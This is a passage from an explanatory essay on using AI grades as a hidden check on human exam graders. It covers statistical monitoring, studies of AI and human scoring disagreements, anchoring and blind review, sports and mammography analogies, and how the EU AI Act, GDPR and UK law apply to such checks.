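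It shows up in the average discrepancy. A single discrepancy has a spread of 7.2 points, but the average of 60 has a spread of 7.2 ÷ √60, or 0.93. An average of −3 is more than three times that spread. A fair grader would have an average that far from zero in only about one batch in 800.

ETS researchers have worked on this kind of monitoring for years. Wang and von Davier (2014), in *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters*, proposed methods for tracking human and machine scores over time so that a testing programme can detect and correct changes in severity. Wang, Zechner and Sun (2018), in *Monitoring the Performance of Human and Automated Scores for Spoken Responses*, used Shewhart charts, which factories use to detect when a machine needs adjusting. The chart plots each batch's average and usually triggers an alarm when that average is more than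 three standard errors from the expected value. In the example, such a chart would flag the severe grader about 59% of the time after 60 scripts and about 94% after 120.

The AI needs monitoring as much as the human graders do. When Yeadon and colleagues tested models without any marking guidance, the average gap between a model's essay grades and the human average ranged from 9.6 to 25.1 points across models. If an office switched models halfway through an exam season, all its graders could suddenly look lenient or severe.

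The averages are also fair only if graders have comparable scripts. If the AI pulls grades toward the middle, as in the stretching example, a grader whose students deserve 70 on average would appear 4 points too generous. If that grader were in fact 3 points too severe, the two effects would nearly cancel and the chart would show nothing wrong. Graders who handle different questions are also hard to compare. In the sociology exam, two teaching assistants each graded one question, so Olivos and colleagues could not tell whether a poor match with the AI came from the assistant or the question. Assigning scripts to graders at random would solve most of this.

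The same averages can reveal that an AI treats groups of students differently. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, found that ETS's e-rater program and human raters gave nearly identical average scores to most groups, but that e-rater scored essays from mainland China much higher than the human raters did. According to the full chapter in Wendler and Bridgeman, e-rater's average on one type of GRE essay was 3.74 out of 6 and the human average was 3.29. That gap of 0.45 is close to the half-point difference the GRE allowed before calling in a second reader. The researchers suspected that coaching schools had students memorise long, grammatical passages that e-rater couldn't recognise as off topic.

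For African American test takers, the difference was reversed. On the other type of essay, people gave them an average of about 3.3 and e-rater gave them about 3.1. If the machine scores a group too low, a harsh human score is closer to the machine's, so the check is less likely to flag it. Strong students face the same problem when an AI undervalues excellent essays.

An office could subtract each group's average gap between human and AI grades before flagging individual grades, but that assumes people grade every group fairly. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, considered whether e-rater, the human raters or both were at fault. They found that people seemed to apply rules and conditions, while e-rater added up weighted features. A person might refuse a high score to any essay that ignores the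 question, but under e-rater's method good grammar can make up for it. A persistent gap between groups is a reason to investigate, but doesn't by itself show whether the people or the program are biased.

### What people found when they looked again

No More Marking, the company that has AI rank students' writing, reports the most encouraging results, but its early trials went badly. It asked a language model for a numerical grade and compared it with the average from a large group of teachers. According to the company's *Can you find the AI howler?*, the model disagreed in "a significant minority of cases", and some of its decisions looked plainly wrong.

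The company then switched to comparative judgement, on a scale from about 300 to 700. Teachers also compared some pairs of scripts, and agreed with the AI's scale 80% to 85% of the time. Many of the disagreements were trivial, such as preferring a script at 643 to one at 644. About one judgement in a thousand was a large disagreement. The company reviewed all of these, asked schools to review them too, and concluded that every one was a human error.

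No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* also blames human error for the very largest disagreements across nearly 200,000 pieces of writing, but reports some AI errors among smaller ones. The biggest disagreement was over a script that was hard to read. The AI's transcription showed that the writing was good, which the company thinks the teacher had missed.

By March 2026 No More Marking was more cautious. Its *What to do if you spot an AI error* puts larger disagreements at 0.5% to 1% of judgements and says that most, but not all, are human errors. The most common AI mistake is transcribing messy handwriting as something better than the student wrote. So handwriting can mislead either the teacher or the AI, and in both cases the AI's score is higher than the teacher's.

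The company sells the system and doesn't describe its reviews as blind. A reviewer who knows which verdict came from the AI and hopes the AI is right may find human errors more easily. The finding is still plausible for this method. The AI's scale combines thousands of comparisons, so its random errors should be small, while each human verdict is one teacher's quick choice between two scripts. Under those conditions, the formula for the human share predicts that people will cause most of the large gaps.

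By contrast, the physics study compared GPT-5.5 with official scores that examiners had already double-checked, and the researchers mostly found the AI at fault in the larger disagreements. It gave partial credit to work that only looked plausible, overvalued correct final answers with faulty reasoning, and missed features that a diagram needed.

The researchers tested this explanation by rewriting some of the rubrics. One quantum mechanics question offered 3 points for a particular diagram and a mathematical description, and the AI had been giving credit for the wrong kind of diagram. A new rubric listed each required element with its points. The average gap fell from 1.1 points to 0.4, and exact agreement rose from 15% to 45%. The official scores stayed the same, so much of the original gap probably came from the AI or its instructions. However, the team wrote the new rubric after studying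 disagreements on the same scripts, so the AI may have moved closer to the official scores even where those were wrong. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* recommends repeating the test on a fresh exam.

The AI showed some of the skill needed to check human grades. One student had drawn the required sketches on later pages, outside the answer box, where a hurried grader could easily miss them. The AI found them and gave full credit.

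Yeadon and colleagues examined the most extreme disagreements, in which five models all gave full marks where people gave zero, or the reverse. When the models had no solution to work from, this happened on 22 of the 1,151 short questions. The researchers attributed these disagreements to model errors: the models had accepted wrong numbers that looked reasonable and rejected correct answers because of rounding. In one case, all five gave zero to an answer that a 100-metre field is 9.361 yards longer than a 100-yard one, because the expected answer was 9.4. With the correct solution in the prompt, 14 such cases remained, and in 12 of them the models were too harsh.

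Here too the human grade had an advantage, because it was normally the majority verdict of three markers and one person's mistake would rarely change it. A hidden check would compare the AI with a single grader who might be tired, so large gaps would presumably include more human mistakes than in either physics study. But the AI would still be giving grades directly, the method that No More Marking abandoned, so there is little reason to expect it to match the company's near-perfect record. The small Claude Code study described earlier falls between these extremes, with 11 of 19 second looks changing the human grade, but its researcher could see both grades.

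### The test nobody has published

None of these studies had people re-grade both flagged and unflagged work blind and compare the results. ETS's research on demographic gaps came closest. Expert raters rescored and reviewed some of the essays whose scores differed most, according to Wendler and Bridgeman. Their review can help explain why the scores differed, but without ordinary essays for comparison, it can't show whether human mistakes are more likely when the gap is large.

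A proper test would start after normal grading, with the AI grades still hidden. The office would draw perhaps 100 flagged scripts and 100 unflagged ones with similar human grades. Matching the human grades matters because an AI that grades too close to the middle flags many very good and very weak scripts, and extreme human grades are more likely to contain error anyway. Three experienced examiners would then grade each script independently, without seeing any earlier grade or knowing which scripts were flagged. Averaging their grades would cut a single examiner's typical error of 4 points to about 2.3.

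The researchers could then count slips in each group. If 15% of flagged scripts and 2% of unflagged ones contained a slip, they would very probably detect the difference with samples of this size. They could also plot how far each original grade was from the panel's average against its discrepancy with the AI, and fit a line. Its slope estimates the human share of a gap. In the first worked example, leaving slips aside, it would be 0.31. A slope near 1 would support No More Marking's view that people cause the big disagreements, and a slope near 0 would mean the check mostly finds the AI's mistakes.

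With three readings each, 200 scripts would take 600 readings, which a large exam board could manage in one season. A single university department might need to pool its scripts with those of other departments. It would still have to analyse each exam separately, because an AI that checks calculus grades well may be useless for checking essay grades.

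## Does a hidden check leave graders uninfluenced?

According to *Beyond human subjectivity and error*, graders "would not be influenced in their thought process". But a university can hardly keep the check secret from its own staff, and some graders will learn that the AI disagreed with them. Reviewers also know before they open a flagged script that its grade is in doubt.

### What a flag gives away

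Suppose software flags any difference of 3 points or more on a question worth 10 points. A grader gives an answer 9 points and later learns that it was flagged. The AI must have given it 6 or less, since 12 would exceed the maximum. The grader has never seen the AI grade but now knows that it is at least 3 points lower than their own.

A flag on a 5 reveals less about the AI's grade, because the AI could have given 0 to 2 or 8 to 10. If the flag also shows the direction of the difference, the grader can rule out one of those ranges. A grader whose 9 is not flagged can also work out that the AI gave between 7 and 10, a narrower range than a flag would have left.

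Instant flags would be the worst option, because a grader could use them to work out the AI's grade. Suppose the software flags differences of 3 points or more, grades are whole numbers, and the AI gave 5. The grader enters 9 and gets a flag, tries 8 and gets another, then tries 7 and the flag disappears. The AI's grade must be at least 3 points from 8 but less than 3 from 7, so it is 5. To prevent this, the software has to lock each grade before comparing it with the AI's.

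| What the first grader hears | What it gives away | Which grades it can change |
|---|---|---|
| A flag on one answer | The AI gave 6 or less, if the grader gave 9 | That answer, if it is still open, and similar answers later |
| A flag with a direction | The same for a 9, but much more for a 5 | As above |
| A flag with the AI grade | Everything | As above, with a precise number to move towards |
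| An alert about a whole batch | Roughly how much stricter or more generous than the AI the grader is on average | Every later grade |

On a longer scale, telling graders whether the AI grade is higher or lower is nearly as informative as showing them the grade. In the invented 100-point exam from earlier, human errors had a spread of 4 points and AI errors had a spread of 6. With a threshold of 12, and ignoring slips, nine in ten flagged gaps would be between 12 and 19 points. A grader who knew the threshold and the direction could add 15 points to their own grade or subtract 15 from it, and usually get within 4 points of the AI grade.

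A batch alert can't anchor a grader's view of a particular essay, because an average difference of −4 points over 100 exams gives almost no information about any one of them. But it may have a wider effect, since a conscientious grader might respond by adding 4 points to everything from then on, including work the AI had also graded low. If the AI's grades were too high, the alert would have led the grader to repeat that error for every later student.

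The simplest protection is not to tell the initial graders about individual flags, or at least not until the exam is over. In a small department, they may find out anyway when they see that a colleague has changed one of their grades from a 9 to a 6.

### Knowing that a machine is checking

Some of the best evidence on how experts behave when a machine may contradict them comes from professional tennis. In 2006, tournaments began letting players challenge a line call and have it settled by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball and shows the result on a stadium screen. Officials still called each ball without seeing Hawk-Eye's result. Because Hawk-Eye had already been recording where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge, *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) could compare officials' original calls in 109 men's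 matches without review and 589 with it.

The officials don't seem to have become careless. For balls landing within 100 mm of a line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a relative drop of about 8%, though a difference that small could be chance. The type of error changed more. Mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, for balls that landed up to 20 mm out, while mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed up to 20 mm in.

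Officials apparently leaned towards wrong "in" calls because these are easier to correct under the rules. When Hawk-Eye reverses one during a rally, the challenger wins the point. A wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued, so the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Officials also adjusted during matches, becoming less likely to repeat whichever type of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed.

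The comparison has weaknesses. Tournaments didn't adopt review at random, and most of the matches without it came earlier. When the researchers compared only events observed both with and without review, the shift in errors was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant.

I don't expect the effect to be the same size in grading. Hawk-Eye is accurate to a few millimetres and a ball is either in or out, whereas a grader can often say, with good reason, that the AI is wrong. Almog and colleagues expect their results to apply mainly where the machine is very accurate. A crowd also sees a call overturned, while only two or three people may know about a changed grade. Graders who expect a check will probably still try to avoid the errors that are worst for them, which aren't necessarily the errors that matter most to students.

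A grader who wants to avoid flags is usually safest giving a middling grade. In the earlier example of an AI that leans towards the middle, an essay that deserves 80 gets about 72 from the AI, give or take 3.6 points. With a threshold of 12, a grader who correctly gives 80 has a 13% chance of a flag. Giving 76 instead cuts the chance to about 1%, but the student loses 4 points.

Graders could also turn to outside tools for help. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images, telling about half that a person would judge the captions and the rest that ChatGPT would. The people who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions in less time, and the captions were worse for their length. These people were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, which the researchers judged mainly by whether they pasted in text.

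The captions decided people's bonuses, so the pressure was more direct than in a hidden check. But a grader who is tired of flags could easily ask a chatbot to grade an essay and stay close to its answer. Leading models tend to agree with one another about essays, so that grader would in effect have seen the hidden AI grade.

### Learning to grade like the AI

Examiners can change how they grade soon after receiving feedback. In *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* (Sykes, Novaković and colleagues, 2009), 33 experienced examiners graded 100 answers to a 30-point GCSE English question in five batches of 20. After the second batch, 18 examiners received a graph comparing their grades with reference grades that two principal examiners had agreed on, and the other 15 received a graph showing only where they had departed from their own usual standard. The examiners' average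 distance from the reference grades fell from 2.43 points to 2.02 in the next batch and 1.75 in the one after that. Examiners who received more feedback later did no better than those who received it once.

The improvement was similar after both kinds of graph, and no group went without feedback, so practice may explain part of it. Sykes and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which repeated feedback made examiners swing from severe to lenient or the reverse. Still, flags show graders where they differ from the AI, so any adjustment graders make in response would probably be towards the AI's standard.

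Major League Baseball may already provide an example of this. In 2026 it began letting players challenge an umpire's ball and strike calls, with an automated system making the final decision. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4.1 million calls from 2015 to 2026 and found that umpires' strike zone moved towards the machine's by more than the existing trend predicted. Umpires' ability to tell apart pitches on either side of the zone's edge did not improve by more than the trend predicted.

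The league changed the official definition of the zone in the same year, which could account for some of the movement. And because the machine's zone is now the rule in baseball, umpires who move towards it become more accurate, which isn't necessarily true of graders who move towards an AI's opinion of a history essay.

Graders can learn the AI's systematic errors from flags, but not its random ones, which follow no pattern. In the earlier example of essays that deserve 80, about 23% are flagged when graders score them fairly. If graders learn to give these essays 72 on average, as the AI does, only about 3% are flagged. The exam office would see agreement improve throughout the season while its best students lost an average of 8 points.

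Agreement with the AI therefore can't be used to measure how good a grader is. An office can detect the problem by continuing to use seeds, as long as the senior examiners who set the seeds' grades haven't seen the AI's grades. If graders' scores move closer to the AI's but no closer to the grades set for the seeds, the graders are learning the AI's tendencies. The seeds should include plenty of work that the AI is known to misjudge, such as excellent essays and fluent essays that don't answer the question.

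### How people respond to an alert

Hiding the AI grade from the first grader doesn't help much if the reviewer then defers to it, or to the first grade. Examiners agree more with grades they can see. In a 1979 study by Murphy, senior examiners' grades differed from the originals by an average of 2.74 points when the original grades and comments were visible, and by 5.51 when they weren't. Meadows, in *The Use of 'Live' Versus Photocopied Scripts in the First Phase Sample*, found a smaller gap in exams from 2002. Differences between examiners and their seniors were about a third larger on clean photocopies than on scripts that showed the examiner's grades. The photocopies also had grades agreed in advance, which left the seniors less room to be flexible, so anchoring may explain only part of the gap.

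The closest parallel in everyday use to a grading flag is in German breast cancer screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the "safety net" used in the PRAIM study. A radiologist first reads the X-rays before seeing any alert. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious but the AI strongly disagrees, the software marks the suspicious area and asks the radiologist to reconsider. Among 260,739 women screened with AI support, the safety net was triggered 3,959 times and shown 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted 1,077 (48%) of the alerts they saw, which led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right. Examinations with a safety net alert took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30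 seconds for those the AI had left unclassified.

The radiologists didn't accept every alert, and about one in eleven of the alerts they saw led to a cancer diagnosis. But they were reviewing their own decisions while seeing the AI's opinion, and a biopsy could later show whether they had been right to accept an alert. Essay grades have no comparable test. If reviewers change the grade after 48% of flags, the AI may be good at finding mistakes, or the reviewers may be following it. A university that evaluates its AI by counting changed grades can't tell which unless its reviewers work without seeing the AI grade.

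To stay uninfluenced by the AI, the reviewer has to work without seeing either the AI grade or the first grade. If only the AI grade is hidden, a reviewer who sees a 9 and a flag can work out that the AI gave 6 or less, just as the first grader could.

That has a drawback. In Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), 32 examiners used four procedures to re-grade scripts that schools had challenged the year before. The best procedure was to have two examiners grade each script blind and then agree on a grade. It put about 5% to 6% more of the scripts close to the benchmark than an ordinary review, in which the examiner sees the first grade and comments. But a single blind re-grade did worse than the ordinary review, even though the benchmark was the average of those same blind grades, which should have favoured it.

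This is likely because a blind reviewer makes new mistakes and can't benefit from the first grader's comments. If two people's errors both have a spread of 4 points, replacing one grade with the other leaves the spread at 4, while averaging the two grades reduces it to 2.8. A blind second grade is useful evidence about the first but shouldn't automatically replace it.

### A review procedure

These findings point to a review in which the reviewer grades blind and only afterwards compares the result with the first grade.

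| Step | Influence it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the first grader reviews the script | Attachment to one's own grade | A second qualified person, who may be hard to find in a small subject |
| The software hides both grades and all comments | Anchoring on either grade | Clean copies of paper scripts, and the loss of helpful comments |
| The office mixes in unflagged scripts | The expectation that something is wrong | Extra reading |
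| The office fixes the resolution rule in advance | The temptation to choose whichever grade is convenient | A further discussion when the two human grades conflict |
| Grades can go up or down | Reading only for missed credit, or only for excess credit | Some students lose points through a check they didn't request |

Mixing in unflagged scripts is the most expensive step. In the invented exam, a threshold of 12 flagged 111 of 1,000 scripts. Adding one unflagged script for every three flagged ones would add 37 readings, but the reviewer would still know that most of the pile was in dispute. An equal mix would require 222 readings in all, about 22% on top of the original grading. The extra readings would also show how often unflagged grades contain mistakes.

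Even that takes much less work than double marking everything. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports an Ofqual estimate that about four more students in every 100 would get the correct certificate grade if two people graded every English exam and a third stepped in when they disagreed widely. This would take at least 2.5 times as many examiners.

Under one possible resolution rule, a reviewer grades a clean copy of the history essay, which first received 8 out of 20. If the new grade is within 2 points of the first and nobody has found a slip, the 8 stands. If the gap is larger, the reviewer sees the first grader's grade and comments, and the two try to agree on a grade. If they can't, a senior examiner decides. The graders correct any slip, however small. A reviewer who finds the loose sheet and gives 14 would start a discussion with the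 first grader, which the sheet would settle. A reviewer who finds the essay off topic and gives 9 would leave the 8 in place. The AI's 15 isn't used to decide the grade in either case. Unlike the GRE's averaging, this rule doesn't dilute a legitimate grade with another one.

The 2-point allowance is a compromise between accuracy and stability. In Ofqual's experiment, ignoring every change within a set tolerance moved grades further from the benchmark, probably because it overrode examiners' expert judgement. Without any allowance, however, reviewers would often replace one reasonable grade with another. An office that cared more about accuracy could drop the allowance and have two people agree on every reviewed grade, as in Ofqual's most accurate procedure.

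Hiding the AI grade also means the reviewer can't learn from it. The AI may have found an answer on a back page that both the grader and the reviewer overlooked. The software could ask reviewers to confirm that they have seen every page of every script, flagged or not. Alternatively, someone else could read the AI's reasoning after the reviewer has recorded a decision, and reopen the case only for a factual slip. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, tested a related arrangement for mammograms, where the AI flagged cases for a further arbitration review after two people had read them as usual.

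Letting reviews both raise and lower grades matters for the original graders as well as the reviewers. If reviews could only raise grades, a generous mistake would never be exposed, and graders would soon learn that they could grade generously without being corrected. Tennis officials seem to have responded to a much subtler difference between two kinds of correction. The office should finish the reviews before it publishes results, so that it doesn't take points away from students who have already celebrated.

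### When influence is welcome

Defenders of the hidden check can concede most of this and still think the influence does more good than harm. If graders turn every page and add up the totals twice because they know about the check, all students benefit, including the large majority whose work is never flagged. Partly for this reason, exam boards already monitor examiners with seeds, and few people object that seeds interfere with examiners' independence.

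The sports studies give them some support. In tennis, the error rate on shots other than serves fell by 2.3 percentage points, or about a sixth, after review began, although the evidence for that drop is not strong. In baseball, established stars tended to get more favourable calls than other batters, and Lee and colleagues found that this gap narrowed in 2026. A check that made graders less influenced by a student's reputation would also be welcome.

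But the same studies show that a check can improve some decisions and worsen others. On serves landing within 20 mm of a line, tennis officials made more mistakes with review than without it. An exam office that only compares human grades with the AI's also can't distinguish greater care from greater caution, because both reduce the number of flags. The defence works for influence that makes people read more carefully, but not for influence that tells them whether to grade higher or lower. An office can largely prevent the second kind by hiding flags, their directions and the AI's grades from people who are still grading.

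### Measuring what remains

A trial could measure how much influence remains after these precautions. The organisers would randomly assign examiners to four groups. One would grade with no AI check, one would know about a check but receive no feedback from it, one would receive batch alerts, and one would receive flags on individual grades showing whether the AI's grade was higher or lower. Examiners who grade online from home would suit the trial, since they have less chance to discuss the check with each other.

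All graders would grade the same scripts over several weeks. A panel that had never seen the AI grades would have graded these scripts beforehand. Many would be essays that the AI gets wrong in a predictable direction, and some would have an easily missed page. The main question would be whether graders drifted towards the AI's grades on the essays it misjudged. If graders' average grades on those essays have a spread of about 2 points, 60 graders per group, each grading 50 such essays, would probably be enough to detect a drift of a little over 1 point out of 100.

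The number of missed pages would show whether the check made graders more careful or more reliant on it. The Ghanaian evaluators may have relied on AI in this way when they spent less time on answers for which they expected its help. If the graders who only knew about the check missed fewer pages and didn't drift, an office could announce the check and withhold the flags. If they did drift, withholding the flags wouldn't be enough, and the office would have to correct the AI's grading tendencies before using it to check anyone.

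## Who answers for the grade?

A hidden check leaves a person's name on every grade, but the name doesn't show who made the decision. Williamson cites an argument from legal research that an AI makes a decision whenever its output takes effect automatically. Under this argument, the AI is still the decision-maker if an employee approves whatever it produces without question, perhaps because the employer has told them to.

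For the history essay, the answer depends on what happens after the first grader enters an 8.

### No flag, a rejected flag and a changed grade

If the AI gives the essay 10, the gap of 2 is below the threshold of 4, so nobody looks again and the first grader's 8 stands. The grader chose that grade and should be able to explain it. But the AI's result determined whether the essay would get a second reading, and no person considered that question. By the legal test, the machine made that decision, though not the one about points.

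The institution has to answer for that decision, because it chose the AI, set the threshold and accepted that some mistakes would get through. In the invented 100-point exam, the AI caught only 12 of the 20 slips with a threshold of 18. The other eight students can reasonably ask the institution why it chose 18, since the software worked as designed.

Suppose the AI gives an essay 15, and a reviewer reads it, finds it mostly off topic and keeps the first grader's 8. The reviewer answers for keeping the grade, and the first grader still answers for the reasoning behind it. If the exam office instead gave one reviewer 60 flags to clear in an hour, the reviewer might confirm every grade without reading the essays. The AI would not have decided the grade, because nobody acted on its 15, but the student would have missed a review that the institution had promised and left no time for.

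If the reviewer finds the loose sheet and gives a 14, the reviewer is responsible for that grade and the original grader is responsible for missing the sheet. But if the reviewer clicks a button marked "accept AI grade" and moves on, the student gets a 15 that no person chose. The reviewer hasn't done the job, and the institution that provided the button deserves much of the blame.

A supplier should answer for faults in its product, such as software that drops scanned pages, and for accuracy claims it can't support. It is harder to blame a supplier for an ordinary wrong AI grade, because the system is designed on the assumption that some grades will be wrong and a reviewer will catch them. A university that builds its own system, as IU did, also takes on the supplier's responsibilities.

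With so many people involved, each can blame someone else. It is simplest for students if the institution answers to them for the whole process and decides internally who was at fault. *Using AI with confidence*, guidance from the British awarding body NCFE, makes assessors "fully accountable" for their marks even when they use AI tools. That is sensible for graders who can see the AI's output. But if the person who first graded the work never sees the AI grade, they can't be accountable for the AI's failure to flag a mistake.

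### Is a grading check high-risk under EU law?

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including evaluating learning outcomes, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives scoring exams as an example. High-risk systems are legal, but their suppliers must manage risks, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible. Institutions that use them also have duties, such as keeping logs.

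Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status, and a supplier can't avoid that status just by having a person make the final decision.

Software that compares grades essay by essay seems to evaluate learning outcomes, because the AI has to evaluate each student's work before it can compare grades. A supplier might argue that a hidden check evaluates only the graders, but it would have a better chance with an exception in Article 6(3) of the Act.

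The exception covers AI meant to "detect decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns" (*Art. 6 AI Act*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's online copy of the Act). A person must have completed the assessment first, and the AI must not be meant to replace or influence it "without proper human review". Recital 53, in the explanatory text at the start of the Act, gives the example of software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their own grading pattern and flags possible inconsistencies.

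The software in the recital resembles assisted corrective grading, and the Commission accepts that the human review may change the original decision. But the software compares a teacher's grades with that teacher's usual grading, not with new grades from an AI as a hidden check does.

### A fresh grade or a past pattern

The Commission reads "decision-making pattern" narrowly, as a trend in past data about how people decide over time. The software may check whether a decision fits earlier ones, but it must not infer criteria from them and "propose a new assessment". IU's model comes close to doing that, because IU trained it on past grades and then had it grade new answers. A general-purpose language model that works from a rubric has a different problem, because it doesn't use the graders' earlier decisions and so has no pattern to compare a new grade with.

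A supplier could reply that a hidden AI grade doesn't propose anything, because it stays in a database and the reviewer receives only a flag. The Commission's example also gives suppliers some support. It describes an exempt "assessment review tool" that detects when an instructor who used to give high grades for an assignment suddenly gives low ones to students who completed it "in the same manner". Software could hardly identify similar work without assessing it in some way.

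The Commission wants the exceptions read narrowly, though, so the way an institution designs its check matters:

| Type of check | What the software compares | Fit with the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's history | This year's average grade with the same grader's past averages | Good |
| Batch average | The grader's average with the AI's average for the same work | Uncertain |
| Single pieces of work | Each human grade with a fresh AI grade | Weak |

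Comparing a grader's marks with their own past marks is the check that best fits the law, but it is also the least informative. If a history lecturer's average grade was 62 for three years and is 55 this year, the lecturer may have become stricter or the students may have been weaker. Software that hasn't assessed the essays can't distinguish between these explanations or identify a student whose grader missed a page.

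Another exception covers AI that improves the result of completed human work. The Commission's examples include systems that "flag errors or contradictions in finalized human work", which sounds even closer to a hidden check. But the exception doesn't apply if the improvement alters anyone's rights or legal or economic position, as changing a fail to a pass can. A check meant to get wrong grades changed also does more than improve finished work, even if a supplier could argue that the reviewer, not the AI, makes the change.

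Suppliers can't get around the rules by selling the AI grader and the comparison software as separate products. The Commission would assess them together if their combined output materially influences decisions about individuals.

The draft also complicates blind review. For the review to count as "proper", the reviewer has to consider the AI's result together with the material behind the first decision, and the software has to provide information about the discrepancy, not just flag it. A blind reviewer sees none of this, to avoid anchoring. An exam office could probably meet both aims by having the reviewer record a blind grade, then read the first grader's comments and the AI's result before making a final decision. Some anchoring would return at that point, but the office would have a record of how much the reviewer changed the grade.

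### The profiling rule

None of these exceptions applies if the AI profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance or their ability to do a task. A grading check could profile the student, the grader or both.

The Commission expects AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes to profile students "often", and those that do always count as high-risk. An AI grade could well count as profiling, because it is an automated judgement of how well a particular student did, and the draft's account of profiling includes assessments and judgements as well as predictions. Still, a single grade for one answer seems far from a profile of someone's abilities, and a supplier might respond that the AI evaluates an answer and not a person. The data would still be personal if the supplier removed students' names, as the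 Brussels team did, because the office needs some way to match each AI grade to the right student.

Whether a tool that checks graders is exempt depends a lot on how the institution uses the results. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for unusual patterns in officials' past decisions about eligibility can be exempt as long as it isn't used to evaluate staff, for instance in annual appraisals. In another, a tool evaluates recruiters' personal characteristics along with their decisions, which the Commission considers profiling. A tool that alerts the university that a batch of exams needs rereading therefore seems fairly likely to be exempt. If the university puts the same average in the grader's personnel file, the tool probably isn't exempt, and it might also come under Annex III's separate heading for AI that evaluates workers.

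The batch check fits the wording of the exception better than a comparison of single essays does. But its obvious use is to find severe graders and retrain them, and that is where the profiling rule is most likely to apply.

A university or supplier would be wise to treat an essay-by-essay check as high-risk unless the final guidelines clearly exempt it. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exceptions could be narrower than many suppliers expect. Suppliers decide whether an exception applies to their system, but they have to document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. The law firm Steptoe notes that this year's amendments simplified the information suppliers must register but kept the duty to register. The authorities can fine a supplier if they conclude that it misclassified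 its system to avoid the rules.

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. It took comments until 23 July and, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy, promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It appears not to have published one by early December. The final guidelines won't be law, but the authorities will use them as a starting point.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also allows more time to prepare. The duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). From that date, certain institutions will also have to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for these assessments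 until 15 January 2027. Public universities will probably have to do such an assessment.

### When a score becomes a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, so universities in the EU can't wait until 2027 to consider data protection. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but they come with safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene. A grade that decides whether someone graduates would presumably have a significant effect.

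A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a human signs it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in people's protection, because the agency could say it hadn't made the decision and the lender might be unable to explain the score.

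The same reasoning could apply to a reviewer who routinely replaces a human grade with the AI's. The AI grade might then count as the decision, even though the reviewer confirmed it. The court didn't say how often decisions must follow a score before people are drawing on it strongly. If reviewers adopted the exact AI grade after 19 out of 20 flags, the university would struggle to argue that they weren't drawing on it strongly. If they had graded without seeing the AI's grades and arrived at the same numbers, the match would be evidence that the AI was accurate rather than that the reviewers had deferred to it.

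A student whose work wasn't flagged has a weaker case under Article 22, because a person chose the grade before the AI had any effect. The case would be stronger at a university that used to give every essay two human readers and now lets the AI decide which essays get the second one, because the student loses a reading as a result of the AI's decision. The student would still have to show that losing the second reading was significant, which may be difficult without knowing what the second reader would have said.

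The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of Britain's version of the GDPR with rules that depend on whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". A review in which someone reads the essay and can set any grade should easily qualify, but clicking through a queue of AI grades might not.

### Can a student see the hidden grade?

A student in the EU who asks to see the AI's assessment of their work probably has a right to it. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice decided the case of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The court held that both his written answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. The comments counted because they recorded the examiner's opinion of his performance.

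An AI grade attached to a student's essay is also an assessment of that student's performance, so the same reasoning should cover it, even if it never triggered a flag. No court appears to have ruled on this exact point. But a university that calls the AI grade "hidden" should mean hidden from people who are still grading, and shouldn't promise its staff that students will never see it.

Seeing the AI grade doesn't entitle a student to have it as their final grade. The right to correct inaccurate data didn't allow Nowak to change his answers after the exam, and it wouldn't let a student change an 8 to a 15 just because the AI disagreed with the grader. The record would accurately show that the grader gave 8 and the AI gave 15. But if the AI had assessed someone else's essay under the student's name, the record would be wrong and the student could have it corrected.

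A request made during grading could spoil the check, because the student might pass the AI's grade on to the grader. UK law deals with this by letting exam bodies delay their answer to any request for marks made before results come out, until 40 days after the results or five months after the request, whichever is earlier. It also exempts the answers candidates write in an exam from these requests. A student in England might therefore have a right under this law to see the AI's grade for an exam essay but not the essay itself.

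### Ofqual's rules for exam boards

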